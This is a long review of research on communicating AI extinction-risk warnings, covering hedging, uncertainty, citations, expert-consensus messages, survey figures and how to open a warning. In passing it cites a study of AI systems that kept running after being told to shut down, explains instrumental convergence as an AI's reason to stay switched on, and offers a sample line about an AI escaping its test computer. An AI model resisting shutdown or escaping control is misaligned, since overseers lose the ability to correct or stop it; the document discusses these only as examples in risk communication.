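Uncertainty about a danger may affect people differently. In a 2013 experiment by Markon and Lemyre, listed in Gustafson and Rice's table, 434 people read about a risk from tap water. Admitting gaps in knowledge made them more likely to intend to follow the message's advice, while conflicting accounts of the risk lowered their trust in the source. Nakayachi and colleagues gave 750 people an estimate of earthquake risk, and people trusted the scientists more when the estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. Guo and colleagues mention "better safe than sorry" as one reason uncertainty often doesn't change what people intend to do, since someone unsure whether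 water is safe can still decide to boil it.

So a campaigner probably loses less by hedging about the danger than by hedging about the remedy. But the two trials about remedies tested products that people use themselves, whereas governments would have to impose a halt to AI development.

### Whose doubt it is

In a 2008 study, Jakob Jensen had 601 students read news stories about cancer research. The stories varied in how much they said about the research's limitations, and in whether they attributed those limitations to the scientists who did the research or to outside scientists. Students rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy when a story reported many limitations and attributed them to the study's own scientists. Ratings of expertise did not change.

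A later study by Jensen and colleagues points the other way. According to Van der Bles and colleagues' 2019 review, it found no overall effect of uncertainty on trust in the medical profession, but trust was higher when outside researchers mentioned the limitations than when the study's own scientists did. The two studies asked about trust in different people, though. Readers may think better of scientists who admit a weakness, and of medicine in general when its members check each other's work.

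Ratcliff and Wicke (2022), in *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*, repeated the comparison with an American sample and a news story about a discovery in neurogenomics, the study of how genes work in the nervous system. According to Torres Vera's summary in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, it mattered little whether the story called the discovery certain or uncertain. Readers thought the researchers more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty themselves, but trusted the study less when outside scientists raised it.

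That result fits the explanation in the case for measured warnings, where a concession looks honest because it goes against the speaker's interest, while an outsider loses nothing by pointing out a weakness.

Conflict between experts damages trust the most. Van der Bles and colleagues' review cites research on messages about whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the source less when told that half of the experts said studies showed a link and half denied it than when told that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain. Both messages leave the reader equally unsure about aluminium, but when experts contradict each other, some of them must be wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

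*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66 percent of participants thought a source was more honest if it discussed uncertainty in its numbers. Some people may also think such a source is less competent. When a questionnaire combines the two ratings, higher ratings for honesty can cancel out lower ratings for competence, which may explain why some studies found no effect on trust.

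### Warnings about new technologies

When Guo and colleagues split their studies by topic, stated uncertainty slightly lowered credibility for health (d = −0.08). The effects for technology (0.05) and the environment (0.06) were positive but not significant. They suggest that people draw on their own experience when they consider health claims, but see technology as more distant and leave it to experts.

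Experiments on nanotechnology have mostly found that admitting uncertainty has very little effect. According to Gustafson and Rice's review, Retzbach and Maier (2015) followed 945 people over time and found that reading about both benefits and harms made no difference to their beliefs or trust. However, describing both sides is not much like hedging. Binder and colleagues (2016) gave 243 students news about nanotechnology that contained either caveats about the research or conflict between scientists. The type of uncertainty affected perceived risk only among students who deferred strongly to science. Gustafson and Rice attribute the lower perceived risk to caveats in their text but to conflict in their table, so the study can't be used to judge which is more alarming.

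Electromagnetic fields from mobile phones are a closer parallel to AI, because authorities can't rule out a harm that they haven't established. In two experiments published in 2005, Wiedemann and Schütz found that precautionary advice raised concern, apparently because readers took it as a sign that something was wrong. When an official says that a technology is probably safe but recommends keeping some distance from it, people may remember the recommendation better than the reassurance.

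*RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* examined the question again with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. One group read a basic text about radio-frequency fields, a second also read simple precautionary information, and a third read fuller information on the idea of precaution.

| Average rating | Basic text | Simple precautions | Precautions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
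| Worry | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Trust in the authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in one's own ability to act | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

Worry was 0.17 standard deviations higher in the third group than in the first, and trust was about 0.05 lower. The largest difference was in people's belief that they could do something about the fields, which was more than a third of a standard deviation higher. A radiation authority would probably regard the extra worry as a side effect, while someone warning about AI would welcome it and would have lost almost no trust. But phone users can reduce their exposure by holding the phone further away, and AI warnings seldom offer a step that easy.

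*Communicating scientific uncertainties* (2026) extended this work to a newer hazard, microplastics. It tested messages about their health risks on 1,126 people in Austria, varying the type of uncertainty. The paper describes the earlier evidence as inconclusive.

### Sceptics and believers

Admitting uncertainty can have no average effect on trust even when it raises trust in some people and lowers it in others. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people would welcome uncertainty about evidence they dislike and resent it about evidence they like.

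They first asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. Half of the messages said that this finding was uncertain and explained why. A second study, with 1,001 Americans, did the same for extreme weather, using statements that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900. Both believers and doubters could therefore read a message that supported their views or one that contradicted them.

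The researchers report the results as a regression, from which we can calculate the effect for different readers. The effect of stating uncertainty on trust, in standard deviations, is

effect = a + b × c,

where c is how well the evidence fits the reader's prior belief, in standard deviations above or below the average. For trust in the source in the hurricane study, a is 0.12 and b is −0.41. A reader for whom the fit is one standard deviation above average trusts the source less when it states uncertainty (0.12 − 0.41 = −0.29). A reader one standard deviation below average trusts it more (0.12 + 0.41 = 0.53). The table gives the same calculation for each study and both kinds of trust.

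| Effect of stating uncertainty on | Evidence fits the reader's belief | Average reader | Evidence clashes with the reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: trust in the information | −0.37 | −0.03 | 0.31 |
| Vaccines: trust in the source | −0.18 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Hurricanes: trust in the information | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Hurricanes: trust in the source | −0.29 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The middle column shows the effect a study would find if it ignored prior beliefs, and it is similar to the null results in the meta-analyses. The effects in the outer columns are several times larger. In the hurricane study, people's trust in messages without uncertainty depended heavily on whether they agreed with them. When the messages stated uncertainty, trust hardly depended on agreement.

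If the same holds for AI, people who already fear it will trust a hedged warning less than a blunt one, and people who think the fear is overblown will trust the hedged one more. Campaigners would then have reason to be blunt with supporters and to admit doubt to a sceptical committee, as many already roughly do by instinct.

People who read that hurricanes had become more frequent were also less likely to believe it if they were told this was uncertain, whatever they had thought beforehand. Believers trusted the uncertain message less but were still swayed by its doubt. A hedged warning may therefore make sceptics more willing to listen while making everyone a little less worried. Some of that drop in worry is appropriate if the evidence really is uncertain.

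Other experiments also suggest that admitting uncertainty can win over sceptics. In 1998 Frewer and colleagues found that people opposed to genetically modified food became more accepting of its uses if the information mentioned scientists' uncertainty. In one of Joslyn and LeClerc's climate experiments, numerical uncertainty raised credibility only among people who doubted climate change. Dries and colleagues describe a comparison of persuasive messages with balanced ones, which stated uncertainties along with risks and benefits. Sceptical and neutral people trusted the balanced messages more, while people who were already favourable trusted both equally.

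Van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures is the main evidence against the idea that people's existing views change how they react to uncertainty. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but a range or a vague statement affected both groups alike. Dries and colleagues suggest that the figures weren't controversial enough to bring out a difference. Another possible explanation is that people mind uncertainty about a whole claim, such as whether a vaccine is safe, more than uncertainty about the exact size of a number.

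Rabinovich and Morton (2012) found that people who see science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate research than people who expect science to deliver absolute truths. In *Too sure or not sure enough?* (2026), Strydhorst and Landrum use an American experiment on news about brain imaging to argue that trust may depend on whether a scientist's uncertainty matches what a knowledgeable audience will tolerate.

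National culture may also matter. Guo and colleagues found that stated uncertainty lowered credibility by 0.15 in countries where people tend to feel threatened by unknown situations, such as Japan and South Korea, and had no effect elsewhere. Most of the samples from those countries came from a single study, so the finding is tentative.

### When the facts change

The effects above were all measured soon after people read a message. The better argument for admitting uncertainty may be what happens later, when the speaker turns out to be wrong. The background to Undark's interview with Charlotte Dries, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), is the COVID-19 pandemic, when some experts thought officials had overstated their confidence and lost public trust as the evidence shifted.

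Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, staged such a reversal. They showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a public health authority, which announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The statement came in four versions:

- no mention of uncertainty;
- uncertainty with no reason given;
- uncertainty because the estimate was imprecise;
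- uncertainty because the data did not cover all patients.

Participants rated the authority's trustworthiness, then rated it again after learning that new data did show a link. Trust fell less among people who had read that the original finding was uncertain, and giving a reason for the uncertainty did no apparent harm.

Dries and colleagues' result agrees with the experiment by Batteux and colleagues on disappointing vaccine results, in which people's willingness to get vaccinated also fell less if the first announcement had been uncertain. Because two experiments with different designs found the same result, this is one of the better-supported benefits of admitting doubt. The vague admission still gave protection in Dries and colleagues' experiment, although it had lowered trust when Van der Bles and colleagues tested it in their first experiment.

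Both vaccine experiments began with claims that proved too optimistic, whereas a failed warning about AI would be too pessimistic. If a campaigner says that AI systems will cause a disaster by 2028 and none occurs, people will be relieved as well as sceptical, and nobody will have been harmed by trusting the campaigner. The experiments don't show whether the loss of trust would be smaller in this case or whether people would resent having been frightened for nothing. Participants also learned of the reversal within the same study, while someone who read a warning in 2026 may have forgotten its hedges by 2028, and critics will quote its most alarming sentence.

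Gretton and Mastroianni discuss another way to limit the loss of trust: telling people that uncertainty is normal in science. They cite work by Flemming and colleagues, in which readers who thought a finding was tentative tended to consider the article less credible, unless they then read a message arguing that tentative results are acceptable. Gretton and Mastroianni note that this comparison did not vary the tentativeness itself, and suggest that the reassurance might work better from a separate source.

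### How far a hedged message travels

Trust matters only if people see the message, and uncertain messages may spread less. Olga Stavrova and colleagues examined over 2 million posts about scientific findings on Twitter (now X), using software to measure how uncertain each one sounded, and found that people shared the more uncertain posts less often. Uncertain findings might be less interesting, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which a language model wrote high- and low-uncertainty versions of the messages. Participants again preferred to share the more certain ones.

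Reaching fewer people is the clearest drawback of hedging in the research, and most laboratory studies can't detect it. A message that reaches 20% fewer people has to persuade a 25% larger share of those it reaches to have the same total effect, and nothing in the meta-analyses suggests that hedging improves persuasion by nearly that much.

This finding doesn't show that every warning should sound certain. The study measured how often people shared posts about scientific findings, not whether they believed them, and people may share such posts partly to pass on something solid. Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans was hedged and still spread widely. Wide sharing is also of little use to a campaigner who wants to persuade thirty legislators.

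### Hedged warnings about AI

A search of preprints and the wider web found no experiment that randomly assigned people to hedged and unhedged versions of the same warning about AI. The experiments by Battiston and colleagues came close, but their balanced statement added benefits as well as doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also came close. It randomly assigned people to different notices about the risks of asking a chatbot for health information. It tested whether the notices were specific to health and whether they explained how the errors arise, but not how certain they sounded.

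The most suggestive evidence is a set of informal polls in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument for worrying about it, and then estimated again. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 80.

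The researchers then dropped the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest left them unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percent.

AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy". The comparison isn't randomized, because the researchers ran one version after the other, and they also changed how people entered their answers. The answers were also noisy. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, yet people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

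Still, O'Keefe's meta-analysis would lead us to expect roughly this reversal, from mostly upward to mostly downward, when objections go unanswered. The reversal is weaker evidence about hedging, because a word like "may" doesn't give readers reasons to disagree, as a list of counterarguments does. One reader of the post proposed following each counterargument with a reply to see whether estimates would rise again. The two-sided experiments suggest they would, if the replies were good.

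## Do citations and expert agreement make a warning easier to accept?

To keep a warning from sounding like mere opinion, a speaker can support it instead of softening it. The cited warning in the first section does this by mentioning a study in which AI systems kept running after researchers told them to shut down. The speaker could also say how strong the evidence is or how many experts agree. A study will impress people who think published research is usually right, and expert agreement will impress people who trust the experts. Researchers have tested these appeals separately, mostly on topics other than AI.

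### Naming the source

In *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, O'Keefe (1998) pooled experiments that gave everyone the same facts but told only some people the source. In the 13 comparisons where nothing else differed (2,106 participants), naming the source made a message slightly more persuasive (r = 0.07, or a d of about 0.15). It also made the speaker seem more credible (r = 0.17, or a d of about 0.34), though that figure comes from only four comparisons and 553 people.

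As O'Keefe points out in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, every extra detail gives listeners something else to object to. But citations may still help a speaker persuade people by making the speaker seem honest and well informed. If that were the whole explanation, speakers whom the audience distrusts should benefit most, because they have the most credibility to gain. O'Keefe found no such pattern, although few of the experiments could have revealed it. References therefore may not overcome people's suspicion that an AI executive is selling something.

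Most of the researchers tested the effect of citing sources that people would respect. Two experiments used poor sources, and citing them was worse than citing nothing in one and better in the other.

Hornikx (2006), in *Cultural Differences In The Persuasiveness Of Normatively Strong And Normatively Weak Expert Evidence*, tested whether experts are more persuasive when they work in a relevant field. In two earlier experiments that Hornikx reviews, an expert's word was more persuasive than a single anecdote and at least as persuasive as an explanation of causes. In this study, 300 Dutch and 300 French students judged claims, for example that waiters earn bigger tips if they repeat orders word for word. A professor from either a relevant or an unrelated field supported some of the claims. The Dutch students found the professor from the relevant field more persuasive, while the French students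 found both equally persuasive.

Hornikx suggests that French schools teach pupils to see teachers as all-knowing. But the French students were also no more persuaded by good statistics than by poor ones, so they may just have read less closely. Either way, the result matters for AI because warnings often rely on authorities from other fields. Soares's book carries praise from the economist Ben Bernanke, which some readers, but not all, will probably give less weight than praise from a computer scientist.

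### What readers make of "peer-reviewed"

Speakers often mention that a study is peer-reviewed, meaning that other researchers checked it before a journal published it. Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before peer review.

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, asked 204 people in Germany and 466 in the United States to rate the credibility of five findings, such as that poverty drains people's attention. Some read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles and others that they came from preprints, though all five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.24 for the peer-reviewed version and 4.09 for the preprint version in Germany, and 4.73 and 4.58 in the United States. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people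 find the two equally credible unless someone explains what peer review is.

That claim may be slightly too strong, because both differences are in the same direction and combining the two experiments gives an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, at the edge of significance. Even people who couldn't define "peer-reviewed" may think it sounds vaguely good.

The gap was wider when participants read an explanation of peer review. Among 113 German students who read a paragraph about it, the peer-reviewed findings scored 0.70 standard deviations higher. But the paragraph called peer review the gold standard, which probably made the expected answer obvious. In an experiment on 727 Americans with a shorter, more neutral explanation, the gap was 0.25 to 0.33. Adding only a statement that preprints are not peer-reviewed produced a gap of 0.21.

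Chelsea Ratcliff, Alice Fleerackers and colleagues tested the effect of putting the word "preprint" in a news story. University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?* reports that the label made no difference, even with a brief definition. According to Lab Manager's *People Don't Know What a Preprint Is. Here's Why That Matters*, 75 percent of participants gave definitions that showed they didn't really understand the term. The blog Absolutely Maybe describes research in which some people thought "preprint" meant complete and credible work that hadn't yet appeared in print.

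Differences in participants' attention may explain why the two teams got different results. Wingen and colleagues excluded people who couldn't say how the findings had been published, even after a second reading. This removed 277 of the 753 people in their first American experiment, or 37 percent. Some of those excluded may have been bots or bored paid workers, but people who skim the news aren't very attentive either.

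"Peer-reviewed" therefore adds very little for a general audience. A speaker could instead say that independent scientists checked the study before it was published, which means the same thing in more familiar words. These experiments did not test that phrase in a warning, and the explanations of peer review worked better on people who already knew something about scientific publishing.

### Grading the evidence

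Many health bodies, and the United Nations' climate panel, rate the quality of evidence with a short label such as "high" or "low". Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested such labels on 6,489 people in Britain early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read an estimate of how many people who tested positive would die (8 in 100 in the first of three experiments). Some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence for it. Participants then rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the figure was, and how much they and the government should base decisions on it.

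The table shows the results of the third experiment, in standard deviations, compared with people who read nothing about quality. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| What the text said about the quality of the evidence | Trust in the figure | Use in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| It is high | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| It could be high or could be low | −0.22 | −0.29* |
| It is low | −0.31* | −0.28* |

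Praising the evidence had little effect and criticising it had more, probably because people assume a published figure has decent evidence behind it until someone says otherwise. Participants treated evidence of unknown quality much like bad evidence. Whether the stated reason for low quality was missing data or disagreement between experts made no clear difference. The only sign that praise can work came from the second experiment, where mentioning strong agreement among experts raised trust by 0.24. In the third experiment, the same kind of sentence raised it by 0.18, which was not significant.

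If this carries over to AI, telling people that the evidence for a danger is strong will do almost nothing, and telling them it is limited will make the claim seem less reliable. But the participants were rating a figure, not the person who gave it. Janssen and Jucks' scientist gained trust by admitting gaps, so admitting that the evidence is limited may make a speaker seem more trustworthy even as it makes the claim seem less reliable.

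Leaving out the label on the quality of the evidence can also mislead listeners. If they assume the evidence is good, a speaker who knows it is thin and doesn't say so benefits from their mistake. It may be fairer to describe what researchers did, such as how many systems they tested and whether the shutdown took place in a laboratory, so that listeners can judge the quality themselves. The experiments didn't test this option.

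### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate campaigners often tell the public that about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on messages like this, of which 33 were about climate change, eight about genetically modified food and two about vaccination. Reading one message raised people's estimate of how many scientists agree by g = 0.55, but raised their own belief in the scientific fact by only g = 0.12. By the formula in the first section, about 53 percent of the time, someone who read the message would hold the belief more strongly than someone who didn't.

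The difference between the two figures makes sense because they measure different things. To estimate how many scientists agree, someone who has just read "97 percent" only has to remember the number and not reject it. To believe more firmly in human-caused climate change, they must also take the agreement as a reason to believe. Psychologists call this two-step process the gateway belief model.

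People can accept that nearly all scientists agree without changing their own beliefs. Some think scientists are biased, and others hold views that depend more on their politics or experience than on what scientists think. Many participants also had limited room to increase their belief, since the average before the message was already 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the change in belief (0.12) by the change in perceived agreement (0.55) suggests that about a fifth of the change in perceived agreement carried over into belief.

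The larger figure may also be too high. In five of the experiments, researchers excluded participants who failed a question about the message, which removes the people the message did not affect. Without those experiments, the effect on perceived agreement falls to 0.44. In experiments with plans published in advance, the effect was 0.36 on perceived agreement and 0.08 on belief, and the effect on belief was not distinguishable from zero.

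Messages about scientific agreement on climate change or genetically modified food have a small but unusually consistent effect on belief. The prediction interval runs from 0.04 to 0.20, whereas most of the intervals that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated included negative values. Such a message should therefore nearly always strengthen belief a little.

Telling people that experts agree may help more if they know what scientific agreement is. According to Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change*, explaining the term before stating the agreement corrected people's beliefs about genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change, where opinions are probably firmer.

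A warning can aim to change more than beliefs. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) notes that in the United States the consensus message has also raised worry and support for public action. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues caution that beliefs are generally easier to change than support for policies.

### How each side can cite AI researchers

Messages about expert agreement also raised support for AI in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Someone who warns about AI has a harder job. The levels of expert agreement in Van Stekelenburg and colleagues' collection were all at least 82%, and AI researchers agree far less than that about extinction.

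How much experts agree depends on what they are asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey in which AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 experts, most of them academics, whether they agreed with a list of statements. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and let them name their main worry in their own words.

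| Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | Half said 5 percent or more |
| Field | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78 percent agreed |
| Field | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 percent agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3 percent named existential risk |
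| O'Donovan and colleagues | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 9 percent said they do |

One person could give all the answers in the right-hand column. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and think colleagues should take it seriously, but also think that newspapers exaggerate it, worry most about criminals because they are already using AI, and expect AI to do more good than harm overall. Campaigners could cite her first two answers in support of their view, and their opponents could cite the other three. At least 21 percent of Field's experts agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, since 78 percent agreed with the first statement and 43 percent with the second.

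A campaigner and an opponent can both cite expert opinion accurately. The campaigner can say that half of the researchers in a large survey saw at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and the opponent can reply that only 3 percent named it as their main worry. The opponent can also point out that when The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

Critics think the wording of the AI Impacts survey produced alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part. Some questions asked people to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how extinction would happen.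 Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered that it matters whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. But their own question undercounts concern about extinction, because it asks for "one thing" and so leaves out everyone who ranks extinction second. They also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 percent, although most people who fear extinction expect it to happen through losing control of AI. Even together, the two categories come to about 7 percent, less than malicious use alone (11 percent).

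The 3 percent figure is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers as a group are terrified of extinction, but poor evidence that the risk isn't real, because few people worry most about something they consider 5 percent likely. Field's 78 percent is just as easy to misuse, since someone can agree that researchers "should be concerned" without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

All three surveys reflect only the minority of invited people who responded, which was about 14 percent for AI Impacts, 10 percent for Field and under 8 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues. Field also recruited from a fellowship for AI safety researchers, who were far more worried than the academics and engineers but made up only 9 percent of the sample. AI has advanced a great deal since these surveys, so the same people might answer differently today.

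Citing the experts' 5 percent can also reassure people. In the AI Impacts polls of the public, the argument from expert opinion was the least successful of the eleven at raising people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. One reader of the results pointed out a likely reason. The argument put the experts' estimate at around 5 percent, but participants' estimates before reading anything averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11, so many participants had reason to lower theirs.

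The ranking could be partly luck, since there were only about 45 people per argument. But if the reader is right, a speaker who cites experts should check what the audience already thinks, because a figure that shocks people who had never considered the danger will calm people who had feared worse.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists and executives in AI signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who warn about AI have cited it ever since because it is short and its signatories are famous.

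The list of names on the statement proves that some serious experts worry about extinction, so a listener who thinks only cranks and outsiders do is wrong.

The statement can't show how many experts agree, because nobody counted those who declined to sign or disagreed with it. It also gives no probability. Governments prepare for nuclear war without thinking it likely, so someone who put the risk from AI at 1 percent could honestly sign, as could someone who put it at 50 percent. Field cites one researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, and another, Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The statement also doesn't specify how AI might kill everyone, when, or what anyone should do about it. A signatory might favour a halt to AI development or be racing to build the next system.

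The appeal to authority is therefore reasonable but weak. Relevant experts deserve our attention, and when nearly all of them agree, we can usually rely on them without checking. When they disagree, a list of experts from one side shows that the question is open, and we need their reasons, which the statement doesn't give. The appeal may be least persuasive to people who doubt the character of AI scientists, as many Americans do.

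Agreement with the idea varies by audience. Kestin and Soares cite a survey in which only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, well below the share of American voters who agreed. A later section covers why people reject the idea.

### When another expert disagrees

When a warning relies on experts, opponents may respond with experts of their own. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested what makes a dissenting expert effective. In three experiments, 320 Australian students, online participants and members of the public each read 16 short news articles. In each article, a scientist reported a finding, such as that moonlit nights draw a bird called the northern black swift above 4,000 metres, and a second expert called the finding debatable.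 The second expert worked in either the same field or a different one, and in some articles had something to gain from disagreeing.

In all three experiments, people trusted the first scientist more, and believed the finding more, when the critic came from a different field. Among the students, the difference in trust was 0.39 standard deviations. A critic's vested interests, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills, mattered much less. They had some effect on the students but little on the other two groups.

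Every participant read a disagreement, so the experiments can't show how much a critic hurts a scientist compared with having no critic. In Guo and colleagues' meta-analysis, reported disagreement lowered attitudes by 0.12, as much as reported agreement raised belief. The experiments also used uncontroversial topics, and a company name in the middle of a sentence is easy to miss. Readers probably notice the company more when OpenAI's head of global policy criticises "Doomers".

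Still, the results suggest that campaigners may answer a critic more effectively by showing that the critic works in another field than by pointing out who pays them. That is harder in a debate about AI, because it isn't obvious which field is the right one. Of Field's experts, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, so even a professor of machine learning may not be the ideal expert on whether AI could escape control. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will have reasons to stay switched on, and the mechanism warning in the first section is based on it.

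Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and thinks explanations of AI safety should start with the basics. Unfamiliarity may partly explain why these experts aren't worried. But people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, so the survey can't show that reading would change their minds. A sceptic could also argue that AI safety specialists chose the subject because they were already afraid.

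### Citations and hostility

No published experiment seems to have added a citation to a warning about AI and measured anger, counterarguing or a feeling of being manipulated. The AI Impacts polls recorded probabilities and how compelling people found each argument. The studies of preprints and evidence labels measured credibility, trust and intended use.

The nearest evidence is about climate change, where several researchers have found that messages about scientific agreement provoke reactance in American conservatives. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to check whether this made the messages backfire. They found a small improvement in attitudes (g = 0.09), which didn't differ significantly by political affiliation. So some conservatives may resent being told what scientists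 think, but the messages don't seem to worsen their attitudes. Because the combined figure measures attitudes, it is little help in estimating how many people the messages annoyed.

Citing a specific study might provoke less resistance than citing expert agreement. A doubter who reads that "nearly all scientists agree" must either give in or oppose the scientists, and reactance theory predicts that people will resent this kind of pressure. Citing a study of AI systems that ignored an instruction to shut down gives the doubter evidence to examine. In the thermostat experiment, giving a reason reduced reactance to an unwelcome temperature, and evidence might do the same for an unwelcome prediction. Researchers could test this by giving people the blunt warning alone, with the study, or with a sentence about expert agreement, and then asking the usual questions about pressure, anger and critical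 thoughts.

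## Should a warning open with a mechanism, a real incident or the worst case?

After choosing what evidence to cite, a speaker still has to decide how to begin. The table shows four ways to open the blunt warning. The speaker could follow any of them with the claim that people will lose control of AI systems and a great many will die.

| Opening | Example |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | "A system cannot reach its goal after someone switches it off, so a capable enough system will act to stay on." |
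| Real incident | "Last month an AI system got out of the computer where engineers were testing it." |
| Present harm | "Companies are replacing young workers with AI, and children are confiding in chatbots instead of their parents." |
| Worst case | "AI is going to kill a great many people." |

Campaigners are often told to be "concrete", which can mean opening with a mechanism, a real incident or a present harm, but not the worst case. A mechanism can still be abstract, and may describe something that has never happened. A real incident is much smaller than the harm the speaker fears. A present harm is familiar, but it is a different topic, so someone who agrees that chatbots are bad for children hasn't agreed to anything about losing control of AI.

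Most of the relevant studies compare messages with different content, not the same content in a different order, so they are better evidence about what to include in a warning than about what to put first.

### Explaining global warming in 400 words

Some people think a speaker who mentions extinction should explain the mechanism. A Freethink writer argues in *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk,” we need to clarify how it could happen* that extinction is a very specific event and needs a very specific explanation. The writer also complains that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to be asked twice at a Senate hearing before he described his worst-case scenario.

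The best evidence that a short explanation can change minds comes from research on climate change. Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, asked 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego how global warming works. Only 12 percent mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly mentioned that the gases absorb light. Yet 80 percent accepted that the Earth was warming, so most of them accepted it without knowing the mechanism.

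The mechanism of global warming can be explained in 35 words. The Earth turns visible sunlight into infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy escapes slowly. When people add more of these gases, it escapes even more slowly, and the Earth gets warmer.

In several later experiments, people read a 400-word version and rated their acceptance of global warming before and after. In others, they guessed the values of a few statistics and then learned the true figures. The table shows four of these experiments, with acceptance rated from 1 to 9.

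| What people learned | Participants | Before | After | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 80 students | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| Mechanism | 38 online workers | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Seven representative statistics | 38 online workers | 6.4 | 6.8 | not measured |
| Two misleading statistics | 45 students | 6.5 | 6.2 | not measured |

The explanation raised acceptance by about a third of a point, and most or all of the gain remained four or five days later. That is a small change, but the explanation takes less than two minutes to read. Ranney and Clark also taught the mechanism to 63 high school pupils for a total of 45 minutes over a week, and could still detect gains 34 days later. Pupils who had also learned six climate statistics retained about twice as much of their new knowledge of the mechanism.

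These results support explaining a mechanism, but they don't show that it works better than giving people numbers, since the seven statistics did at least as well. The explanation made people feel more knowledgeable, while the statistics made them feel less so, probably because many people's guesses had been far off. The misleading statistics, which were true but unrepresentative, lowered acceptance by nearly as much as the explanation raised it.

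Unlike the Yale researchers who studied nanotechnology, Ranney and Clark found no sign that liberals and conservatives moved apart. Among the 38 online workers who read the explanation, the correlation between conservatism and the gain in acceptance was −0.03. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.29. The experiments in the table also compared the same people before and after, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Ranney and Clark checked for this in two of the student experiments by skipping the first survey for some students, and concluded that it wasn't a problem.

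Ranney and Clark think mechanisms are special because they can settle a dispute in which two sides quote rival experts and figures and a listener may have no other way to choose between them. Doubters who are given an explanation of the greenhouse effect have to say which step is wrong, and Ranney and Clark think they have no reasonable alternative mechanism to offer.

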